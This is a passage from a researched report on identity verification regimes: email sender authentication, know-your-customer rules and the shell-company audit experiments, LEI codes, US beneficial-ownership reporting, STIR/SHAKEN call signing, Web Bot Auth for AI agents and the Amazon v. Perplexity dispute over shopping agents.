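The records cost nothing to publish, but someone has to understand them and keep them up to date. A large company can assign this to its staff, while a small hotel depends on its web host, which can make mistakes, as Bluehost did in its instructions.

Google and its partners tried to limit the burden by applying the full requirements only to bulk senders. Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, says that many low-volume senders had little to change. In its survey, 36.9% of respondents did not know about the rules. The rules may not have affected them, or they may have been losing some of their mail without knowing why. Smaller senders still need basic authentication for Gmail, and Microsoft strongly recommends SPF, DKIM and DMARC to everyone.

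The threshold also covers more senders than it appears to. According to Palisade, an email security company, Google counts all messages from the same primary domain together and never removes a sender's bulk classification. A small hotel group that sends one Christmas greeting to 6,000 Gmail users could therefore have to meet the full requirements from then on.

The rules may burden organisations that run their own mail servers more than others. Berezin says newcomers struggle to get mail from a new server accepted at scale. Among popular domains with mail service, the share running their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. His data don't show how much of this decline the rules caused, since businesses also move to Google or Microsoft to avoid managing spam filters and servers.

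Websites could set a similar threshold for AI agents, requiring signatures only from operators that make thousands of requests a day. A person running one agent at home then wouldn't need a credential. But a website can apply such a limit only if it knows which requests come from the same operator. Google can count messages by domain because every sender has to name one, but an agent that poses as an ordinary browser doesn't identify its operator.

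## Do identity checks work better when the law requires them?

Google could refuse unauthenticated mail because senders had no other way to reach Gmail users. Most businesses that check identities have less power. A bank that asks for too many documents may lose the customer to one that asks for fewer, so governments have made some checks compulsory for everyone. Compliance has been very uneven. Researchers posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company, which international rules prohibit. Firms in some countries never agreed, but one American firm replied that placing the order should take ten minutes.

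### What a bank has to check

Suppose the company that runs the hotel-booking agent wants to open a bank account. Know-your-customer rules require the bank to verify the company's identity from reliable documents and find its beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls it. The bank also has to understand what the account is for, watch for transactions that don't fit, and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Under the rules' "risk-based approach", a local bakery gets routine checks, while a consultant to a government known for corruption gets much closer ones.

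Banks have to look for the beneficial owner because of shell companies, which have no real business but can still hold money and property. Most are legal, and many simply hold shares or other assets. But if nobody recorded who bought the company, an investigator can trace stolen money to it and no further. Sharman's blog post *Global Shell Games* (2014) cites a review of 213 major corruption cases. In 150 of them, the culprits used shell companies or, more rarely, trusts to launder a total of $56.4 billion. An agent operator could hide in the same way, because a registry might correctly link an agent to a company even when nobody can tell who controls that company.

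Customers usually buy shell companies from corporate service providers, which file the paperwork and pay the government's fee. Some providers are law firms, and others do little besides setting up companies. The identity rules therefore cover these providers as well as banks.

### How the Financial Action Task Force presses countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standard. It cannot make law, so its 40 Recommendations take effect only when governments turn them into national rules, which about 180 countries have promised to do. The FATF and its regional partners then evaluate each country and publish grades. In the evaluations collected for *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), none of the 156 countries fully met the recommendation on how banks identify customers, and 46% got the lowest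 grade.

The FATF's strongest tool is its public lists of countries with weak controls, known informally as the grey list and the black list. A listing warns banks elsewhere to be careful, though it carries no fine. Those banks may then ask more questions about payments from the country or refuse them, which is a serious threat to a small financial centre that depends on foreign customers. The FATF's first list, published in 2000, included the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The United States has much less to fear from a listing, since few banks could avoid doing business with it.

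The FATF's grades are a poor guide to how firms behave. Allred and colleagues compared them with the conduct of corporate service providers in each country. The grades for two of the three relevant recommendations explained almost none of the variation in conduct, and the grade for the third explained less than 4%. A government can improve its grade by passing a law, and the FATF did not test whether firms obeyed it.

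### Customers who did not exist

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID, such as a passport page stamped by a notary. They counted it as partly compliant if it accepted weaker proof, and as non-compliant if it offered a company without any identity document.

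In the basic version, the placebo, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. Other versions added a warning sign, a reminder of the rules or an offer of money. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so any consistent difference in the replies would come from the wording rather than the kind of firm that received it. These are the main results, excluding a separate US sample. The remaining firms refused or asked for weaker proof.

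| What the email added | No reply | Offered a company without ID | Demanded certified photo ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| A mention of the FATF's identification rule | 48.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| The rule and possible legal penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| A customer from a corruption-prone country who works in government procurement | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
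| A customer from a country associated with terrorism who works for a Muslim charity | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |

Across the whole study, firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies and asked for none in 22%. One firm offered the customer with the terrorism profile an anonymous company for an extra $25.

Findley and colleagues conclude that firms were less likely to demand certified documents from the customer who looked corrupt. The table supports this only as a share of all emails. Among the firms that replied, the rates were practically the same, at 33% for that customer and 34% for the placebo. A risk-based approach should have made the rate much higher for the customer who looked corrupt.

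Firms were more wary of the terrorism profile, but they showed it mainly by not answering. Those that answered demanded certified documents about as often as they did from the placebo customer. But silence was not usually a sign of caution. When the researchers wrote again to firms that had ignored them, asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that message too.

Emails explaining the rule did not make firms obey it more often, even though Allred and colleagues report that about 70% of firms in a later survey hadn't known of it. When offered extra money, fewer firms demanded certified documents, but fewer also offered a company without any ID, although that second change could be due to chance.

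The threat of domestic enforcement seemed to work better. In the US sample, saying that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, enforced the disclosure rules reduced the share of emails that drew an offer without ID from 11.1% to 7.6%. Much of that drop again came from fewer firms replying.

### Why tax havens did better

The FATF's rich founding members performed worse than the tax havens they had criticised. Findley and colleagues calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of a company without showing ID. The last column comes from Allred and colleagues, who analysed 1,639 firms and left out the corruption and terrorism profiles.

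| Type of country | Approaches needed per untraceable company | Replies that offered a company without demanding certified ID |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 35.5% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 55.6% |
| Rich countries (members of the OECD) | 7.8 | 51.2% |

The two measures give similar results for tax havens but not for developing countries. Firms in developing countries were less likely than those in rich countries to skip identification entirely, but they often accepted an uncertified copy of an identity document.

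American firms did especially badly. In the US sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied required no identity document, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only ten of the 1,722 American firms asked for notarised documents. Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, whose firms are the most likely to sell companies to foreigners, were among the worst states.

Supervision best explains the difference between countries. Several countries that licensed and regulated these firms had near-perfect records, and no firm in Jersey, the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands ever offered a company without some ID. Many other countries, including the United States, did not license the firms at all. Cost doesn't explain the difference, because poor countries did better than rich ones on the first measure. The experiment therefore shows that an international promise has little effect on a firm that no national regulator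 supervises, but it is poor evidence that legal duties fail.

Supervision may not be the only reason firms in tax havens check identity more often than American firms. Haven firms specialise in foreign customers and would lose their livelihood if their country were blacklisted, while many American firms serve only domestic clients. Oddly, when an email mentioned penalties, the share of haven firms demanding certified ID fell from about 40% to 24%, because more firms stayed silent or accepted weaker proof.

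The researchers never bought the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. This is unlikely, because one of the researchers had reached the final step with 45 such firms in an earlier study, buying three companies, and none of the firms changed its requirements.

### Ten years of new rules

Governments tightened the rules considerably after the first experiment. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a repeat in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, and demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers don't put much weight on this decline in compliance, because the two rounds used different lists of firms and the industry had changed in between, but they found no sign of improvement.

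Britain and the European Union championed the biggest reform of the decade, the public ownership register. Companies had to declare their beneficial owners but did not have to provide proof. The British register came to include a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. True entries can help investigators, and lying may be an offence, but that is unlikely to deter a criminal who is willing to launder money.

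Banks, which regulators watch much more closely than corporate service providers, also failed to distinguish between risky and ordinary customers. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed various shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks treated companies that suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion much the same as those that looked harmless. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which doesn't fit well with the idea that banks knowingly accept risk for profit. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines.

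Senior FATF officials have said much the same. Its president complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers take a "tick-box approach" and don't focus on the real risks. In 2019 its executive secretary described a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. Measured against the four levels of success, know-your-customer rules have achieved near-universal enrolment and a great deal of checking, but the checks are often unrelated to how risky a customer is.

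### Crime prevented and customers turned away

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much crime these rules prevent, because money launderers hide what they do and counts of prosecutions or seizures don't measure deterrence. Findley, Gullo and colleagues note that money-laundering scandals have involved every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of major international banks. The rules clearly don't stop all laundering, but the scandals don't show how much there would be without them.

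The experiments show that the rules create little work for a criminal. Even in tax havens, sending 25 emails would on average produce one untraceable company. The criminal can also write to firms in a laxer country instead, so a country that enforces the rule perfectly can still receive money from anonymous companies formed elsewhere. Website certificates have a similar weakness, since any trusted authority can issue one for any site.

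Legally required checks also burden honest customers. One firm in St Kitts, which Findley and colleagues quote as a typical example of compliance, asked for certified copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, plus two reference letters, one of them from a bank. Someone who rents a room and has no bank account would struggle to provide these. The law requires only that the firm establish who the customer is, but a firm that fears its regulator has reason to ask for more than it needs.

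Responses to the terrorism profile also show how caution can exclude honest customers. About 55% of firms answered the Swedish or New Zealand consultant, but only 42% answered the Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni one. The profile contained no evidence of a crime, so firms would have treated an honest consultant to an aid organisation the same way. Banks also exclude honest customers when they close the accounts of whole groups, such as charities or money transfer companies, a practice known as de-risking. This costs less than investigating each customer, and a bank rarely faces consequences for turning away an honest one.

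### No code, no trade

Financial regulators had more success with a simpler requirement. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial transactions. Governments backed it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the issuers, which check each applicant's details against sources such as company registers. Anyone can look up the result for free.

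Companies had little reason to pay for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) until someone asked for one. In January 2018, new EU trading rules barred investment firms from carrying out reportable trades for companies without an LEI, a policy the industry called "no LEI, no trade". The number of LEIs roughly doubled during 2017, from about half a million to nearly a million. Many clients were still unprepared, so the EU's markets regulator allowed a six-month transition in which firms could apply for an LEI on a client's behalf.

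The rule was effective because it applied when a company wanted to buy shares or bonds, which gave even companies that didn't care about financial stability a reason to get a code. The investment firm could check the code in seconds and had to include it in its report to the regulator, who could easily spot a missing or invalid one.

Keeping the codes up to date has been harder. Holders have to pay a fee and have their details rechecked every year, and a large minority have let their codes lapse. This is partly because the EU's reporting rules require an investment firm to renew its own code but accept a client's lapsed one, so a company that needed a code for one trade has little reason to keep paying. A lapsed code still identifies the same company, but the address or parent company on record may be out of date.

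GLEIF now offers a version of the LEI that software can verify, called the vLEI. Anyone can copy an ordinary LEI into a message because it is public, whereas a vLEI is a signed credential. GLEIF authorises an issuer, the issuer gives the company a credential, and the company can issue credentials to people who act for it, such as a finance director. A recipient checks a credential by following its signatures back to GLEIF, much as a browser follows a certificate chain. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations building such systems for AI agents.

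The hotel could use a vLEI to establish which registered company had authorised an agent. This would solve the problem of two companies with the same name, which made extended validation certificates misleading. But hotels can take bookings from agents without a vLEI, so there is no equivalent of the EU trading rule to drive adoption. An LEI record also doesn't identify a company's beneficial owner, though it can name a corporate parent, so a shell company can have a valid code.

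### A mandate that disappeared

In 2021 the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to deal with anonymous shell companies. The act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

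The US rule requiring companies to report their owners lasted little more than a year for domestic companies. Courts blocked it for a time in late 2024 and early 2025. In March 2025, under a new administration, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against domestic companies, and FinCEN then exempted them. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only about 20,000 companies still have to report. All of them are foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, and they don't have to name American owners.

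The government justifies the change on grounds of cost. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement burdensome for millions of law-abiding owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security. PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings* puts the savings at $9 billion a year, or about $280 for each of 32 million companies. That is modest for most businesses, but every small company had to pay it, while the benefit went to investigators and to people who might otherwise have become victims of crime.

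FinCEN also plans to delete what American owners have already reported. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. They argue that exempting more than 99.9% of the companies the law covers amounts to repealing it, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). The government replies that the law allows the Treasury to exempt classes of companies. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemption stands while the case continues and that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

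Banks must still ask for ownership details when a company opens an account, although FinCEN has to revise that rule as well. This older check has lasted better, perhaps because it is part of a transaction that companies want to complete. The register required a separate form, with a penalty for not filing it, and a company that ignored it could still trade. Unlike the Norwegian registrars that had automated domain signing, American companies had no reason to keep filing once the outside pressure was gone.

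### Signed phone calls

Phone calls have the same weakness as email, because a caller can make any number appear on the recipient's screen. Fraudsters use this to place automated calls, or robocalls, that seem to come from a bank or a neighbour. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of linked standards for signing calls. By May 2026, the companies had been deploying it for about five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026).

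The phone company where a call starts adds a signature with one of three levels of attestation:

- A means that the company knows the customer and has established that they may use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number.
- C means only that the call entered its network at a certain point, for example from abroad.

The recipient's phone company tests the signature and can use the result to label or block the call.

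Most calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, based on data from phone companies that use its software, reports that 41.7% of calls arrived signed (30.1% with an A attestation, 3.3% with a B and 8.3% with a C). The signed share is much higher among the largest companies. TNS (2025), which sells call-screening services, found that 84% of the traffic between seven major providers was signed in the first half of that year.

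Many calls lose their signature on the way, or never get one, because signatures travel over networks that use internet technology, and some smaller companies still use older telephone equipment that can't carry them. One outdated link between two modern networks is enough to remove the signature, which is the kind of obstacle Goldberg and Liu modelled.

The effect on robocalls is hard to see. In TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap*, the seven largest companies' share of unwanted robocalls fell from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later, which TNS credits to call signing. But even at the start, 92% of these calls came from other companies. The falling share also doesn't show that robocalls declined overall, since callers may have moved to companies with weaker checks.

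Robocallers have also learned to get their calls signed. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, the volume of signed robocalls had stayed mostly level over six months. TNS warned in 2026 that even an A attestation had become a less reliable sign of a legitimate call. Some robocallers use a SIM box, a device that sends calls through many mobile SIM cards, so that each call looks to the phone company like an ordinary customer using their own number. The signature is technically correct but doesn't identify who is using the SIM card.

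Phone companies have a conflict of interest because they earn money from the callers they vouch for. In April 2026, seven years after Congress required the signatures, the Federal Communications Commission proposed what amount to know-your-customer rules for these companies. *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) would raise the standard for attestations, tighten oversight and make companies learn more about the providers that pass calls to them.

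### Where a mandate gets its force

The stronger mandates refuse people who don't identify themselves, at a point they can't easily avoid. The weaker ones leave a way around.

| Mandate | What happens without identification | What a check involves | Who inspects the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company formation in well-regulated tax havens | The firm won't form the company | Reading certified documents | A regulator that licenses and audits firms |
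| LEI for trades in the EU | The investment firm can't carry out the trade | Looking up a code in a free database | Financial regulators, using trade reports |
| US ownership reporting before March 2025 | The company risks a penalty but can keep trading | Investigators searching the reports | FinCEN, which relied on the companies' own statements |
| STIR/SHAKEN | The call usually goes through | Software testing a signature | The FCC, which is proposing tighter oversight |

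Phone companies can't copy the EU trading rule because more than half of calls arrive unsigned. A company that blocked those calls would cut off hospitals and schools as well as fraudsters. This is the loss of contact in Ozment and Schechter's model, and a legal duty to sign doesn't remove it until nearly everyone can comply. The EU could refuse trades without a code because any company could get one within days, whatever equipment its trading partners used.

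A quick check isn't enough if it tests the wrong thing. Software can verify a call's signature almost instantly, but the signature only records what the first phone company decided about the caller, and establishing who the caller is remains the difficult part. A passport check takes longer and catches more, but only if somebody makes the firm do it.

Inspection is easiest when outsiders can see whether people comply. The department behind the US order on federal email could scan every agency's domain itself. Finding out whether a firm asked a customer for a passport is much harder, because the evidence is in private correspondence. Regulators can audit the firm's files or, as the researchers did, pose as customers. Findley and colleagues estimate that each reply took a firm only three to five minutes, and their emails revealed failures that were not reflected in the FATF's official grades.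 A supervisor of agent registries could likewise apply for credentials under invented names and see which issuers granted them.

The obvious place for a compulsory check on the hotel's visitor is the payment, because a bank has already identified the person or company whose account the money comes from. The hotel could rely on that work without collecting a passport itself. But the bank hasn't identified the agent or the company that runs it, and a fraudster may be using a stolen card. The check would also miss agents that never reach the payment page, such as those that only copy the hotel's prices or fill its booking form with false reservations that need no deposit.

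## Which AI agents identify themselves today, and why do others not?

The hotel can try to recognise agents before they reach the payment page. In 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, proposed a protocol for this called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI, Google and Amazon now use it to sign at least some of their agents' requests, but most agents still don't prove to websites where they come from. Some operators have no practical way to sign requests, and others would lose business if they did. Amazon's terms, for instance, require AI agents to identify themselves but bar them from customers' accounts, so a shopping agent that complies can look at products but not buy them.

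### How an agent signs a request

Websites have long relied on two weak signs to recognise automated visitors. The user-agent string is a line of text in which a program names itself, and any other program can copy it. The internet address a request comes from is harder to fake, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that cloud companies share addresses among customers and reassign them, so a list of trusted addresses soon goes out of date.

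Web Bot Auth uses a signature instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure in a draft they wrote at Cloudflare and Google. For an agent whose operator owns hotelbot.example, it has four steps:

1. The operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed location on hotelbot.example.
2. When the agent requests a page from the hotel, its software adds a signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address where the hotel can find the key.
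3. The hotel's server fetches the key and keeps a copy for later requests. A proxy, which receives traffic on the hotel's behalf, can do this instead.
4. The server or proxy tests the signature. If it is valid, the hotel can count, limit, admit or block all requests from hotelbot.example as a group.

No issuer has to approve the operator. The hotel knows the key belongs to hotelbot.example because that website has an ordinary certificate. The hotel recognises the operator by its address, not by its key, so the operator can replace the key without losing its reputation.

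A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether a customer authorised the booking. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again under another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

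The minimum signature is also weaker than a hotel might expect. It has to cover only the name of the website the agent is contacting, so anyone who obtains a signed request could reuse the signature for a different request to the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. Operators can make the signature cover more, including the contents of a form, but the draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A hotel that accepts bookings would want the signature to cover the dates and the price.

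Some of Cloudflare's own engineers had doubts about the design. In October 2025, Patton (2025) told the IETF's working group on HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, that he and a colleague feared the mechanism "may be insufficient" for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection it was sent over.

If a thief steals the operator's key, the protocol has no way to revoke it. The operator can remove the key from its website, but the hotel will keep accepting it until the hotel's saved copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. Browser makers, by contrast, can send out lists of blocked certificates, as Mozilla did within three hours of learning about eMudhra's weak keys.

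### More than a year of use without a finished standard

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) described the idea in April 2025. On 15 May, Cloudflare published its proposal, and Meunier brought two drafts to the IETF.

Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, before there was a standard. The same day, it started testing a system that lets websites charge crawlers, which are programs that copy pages automatically. A website can charge a crawler only if it knows whose it is. In August, Cloudflare added a separate category for agents that act on individual users' instructions (Lee, *The age of agents*).

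The IETF approved a working group in October 2025, but the group did not adopt the draft until 1 September 2026, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group has taken responsibility for the document and can still change it. By then, companies had been using the protocol for more than a year. They started quickly partly because a proxy company can turn on checking for many websites at once, much as the Dutch internet provider KPN did with DNSSEC for its customers.

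Signing is less uniform than the list of companies suggests.

| Company | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signs requests from Google-Agent | Experimental, and covers only a subset of requests |
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT agent | Does not show who the user is |
| Amazon | Signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents | One key for the whole service, with separate keys for customers planned |
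| Cloudflare | Checks signatures across its network | Operators must first register their keys |

Vercel, Shopify and Stytch, which provide services to websites and shops, have also added support, according to Rijo. Because Amazon uses a single key, the hotel can tell that a request came through Bedrock AgentCore but not which customer's agent sent it. If one agent misbehaves, the hotel can't use the signature to block only that agent.

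The hotel can trust a signed request from Google, but it can't treat an unsigned one in Google's name as a forgery, because Google signs only some of its requests and may leave most of them unsigned. Google advises websites to keep checking internet addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement. The working group's September version, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), likewise lets websites fall back on older methods. It adds that websites can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender might be a person, a bot or an agent. Ozment and Schechter described this ambiguity 20 years earlier, and it will last until most honest visitors sign.

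### Agents that pay by card

Shops have more to gain from checking agents' signatures than websites that only display pages do. Many shops try to block automated visitors because some test stolen card numbers, but the filters may also stop a customer's shopping agent. A shop that recognises the agent can let it through and complete a sale it would otherwise have lost. The agent's operator gains too, so both have a reason to join.

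In October 2025 Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard to build the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Card networks are well placed to start such a scheme because shops already have to follow their rules to accept cards. However, Visa and Mastercard's earlier requirement for authenticated web connections led online shops to adopt certificates but did not spread them to most other websites.

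A signature also leaves the shop with some risk. If the agent orders the wrong television, the shop may be able to prove which agent placed the order, but it still has to show what the customer agreed to. The shop would benefit more if the card network also covered losses from disputed orders.

There is little evidence of actual use. Rijo reports that the Mastercard scheme carried the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands, with the bank Rabobank. This shows that the technology works, but judging whether shops and customers find it useful would require data on transaction volumes.

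### How many agents identify themselves?

The most widely available figures come from DataDome, a company that sells bot detection. Its *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026) repeats a finding from February that 80% of AI agents don't properly identify themselves. These agents rely on user-agent strings and don't provide identification that a website can verify, such as a published list of internet addresses or a Web Bot Auth signature.

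An agent can therefore fall into the 80% without hiding anything. If it correctly calls itself HotelBot but offers no proof, DataDome counts it alongside agents that pose as people. The 80% is also a share of agents rather than requests, so if a few large companies send most of the requests, a website could verify much more than 20% of them.

DataDome also visited about 700,000 websites using a false name that resembled ChatGPT's, and 79.7% let the visitor in without asking for further proof. This doesn't establish DataDome's conclusion that most websites can't distinguish a real agent from an impostor, because many websites are open to everyone and have no reason to check who is reading a public page. A better test would also have sent the same websites a visitor with an unknown name and another that looked like an ordinary browser, then compared the results.

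Some requests impersonate AI agents, but they made up a small share of the traffic that DataDome examined. The company counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's agent and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT's. The rate was highest for Perplexity's crawler, at nearly 2.4% of the requests made in its name. These figures include only the impostors that DataDome detected.

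Correct identification did not guarantee good behaviour either. DataDome describes an attack on a financial news website that came from one of OpenAI's published addresses and correctly named OpenAI's crawler. A signature would have confirmed the same origin and might have helped the website report the problem to OpenAI, but it would not have made the request safe.

Figures for the web as a whole are even less precise. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half of the traffic to websites on its network is automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part. That total also includes search engines and other bots, so it doesn't show how many agents there are. Meunier and Major say only that most web requests carry no signature. Even Cloudflare can't easily calculate what share of agents sign their requests, because its count of agents would miss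 any that pass for people.

### Recognising agents that don't declare themselves

Researchers have begun to study how much a website can infer about an agent without its cooperation. Fingerprinting means recognising software by its technical characteristics and behaviour, even if it gives no name. *FP-Agent* (2026) had seven commercial and open-source browsing agents carry out tasks on a website built to record its visitors. It then tested how well a classifier could tell the agents apart, using measurements of their browsers and of how they interacted with the page. The paper presents the results as a basis for finer controls than admitting or blocking all automated traffic.

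*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) addresses the related problem of attributing web agents, using evidence from several technical layers. Websites can already buy something similar. The paper cites a commercial service for detecting AI assistants that launched in June 2026.

If a website can recognise an agent's software by fingerprinting it, an operator that doesn't identify its agent can still be blocked, and it loses the chance to prove that the agent is genuine. But a fingerprint is a guess about the software, and an update to the agent could make it unreliable. It also doesn't identify the agent's operator or principal. A test on seven known agents can't show how a classifier would treat one it had never seen.

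A website that fingerprints every visitor to find agents also has to examine people, and it may mistake someone with unusual software for a machine. Researchers were studying how to recognise individual people's browsers long before AI agents became common. Voluntary signatures would be less intrusive, but websites can't rely on them while so few agents use them.

### What an operator gets for signing

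An operator benefits more from signing its agent's requests when more websites treat signed requests better. Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents, compares the signature to a passport, which is only as useful as the number of places that accept it. Google gains less than most operators because websites can already recognise its traffic by its IP addresses.

Small operators may not benefit even if they sign correctly. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical article by Agent Community, explains that operators have to apply for Cloudflare's recognised status, meet its policies and send enough traffic. Cloudflare can withdraw that status if an agent later sends little or no traffic. These rules help Cloudflare's customers avoid unknown or abandoned agents, but exclude someone who runs one agent at home and uses it twice a week.

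Identification can also make an agent easier to block. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced tools that let website owners see which personal agents visit and control their access. Owners can, for example, block certain agents only on pages that carry advertisements. This makes sense for a publisher, since an agent can read an article without its user seeing the advertisements that pay for it. But the signature might then get an operator's agent blocked from a page that used to be open.

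An operator might also fear that a shop will show its agent higher prices or fewer discounts once the shop knows the agent is automated. This is harder to document than blocking, because the shop may not disclose that it treats agents differently. A dispute over a shop blocking an agent has reached a US appeals court.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, so Amazon couldn't tell it from a human shopper. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the website.

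Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to deal with restaurants that may not want to take part. In a September 2026 statement, she said that such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions". A shop that can't recognise an agent can't apply its own rules to it or investigate when something goes wrong.

Perplexity argues that Amazon is trying to suppress a competitor. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes legal analysis, Perplexity says its assistant threatens Amazon's income from advertising and from persuading customers to buy more. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of promoting its own AI tools. Amazon could be motivated by both legitimate security concerns and the benefit of excluding a rival.

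In March 2026 a district judge ruled for Amazon under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without permission after Amazon told it to stop. The order would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and it never took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

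On 4 August the appeals court overturned it. The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for using the website but don't contact Amazon directly. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. EFF, the digital rights group that helped create Let's Encrypt, had argued for this interpretation.

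The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer. One judge wrote that the ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

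The ruling is an early order, not the final outcome of the case, and it covers only the two anti-hacking laws, so it doesn't give agents a general right to remain unidentified. The judges said the result might differ for a more independent agent, or for one whose company contacts the website directly. They also didn't rule out claims that Perplexity broke a contract. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the contract claim succeeds, other websites might be able to legally enforce an identification rule by putting it in their terms.

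Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to Amazon got a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms the users had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and ignores its shop's personalised features. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

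Amazon blocked Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent didn't identify itself, so an agent can't rely on staying unidentified to avoid being blocked. But an agent that follows Amazon's terms is certain to lose access to customers' accounts, while one that ignores them may keep it for a while. As in the earlier example, an operator loses more by being blocked than it can gain from joining. Better cryptography won't change that. Amazon would have to offer identified agents some access that unidentified ones can't get.

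### Agents on a user's own computer

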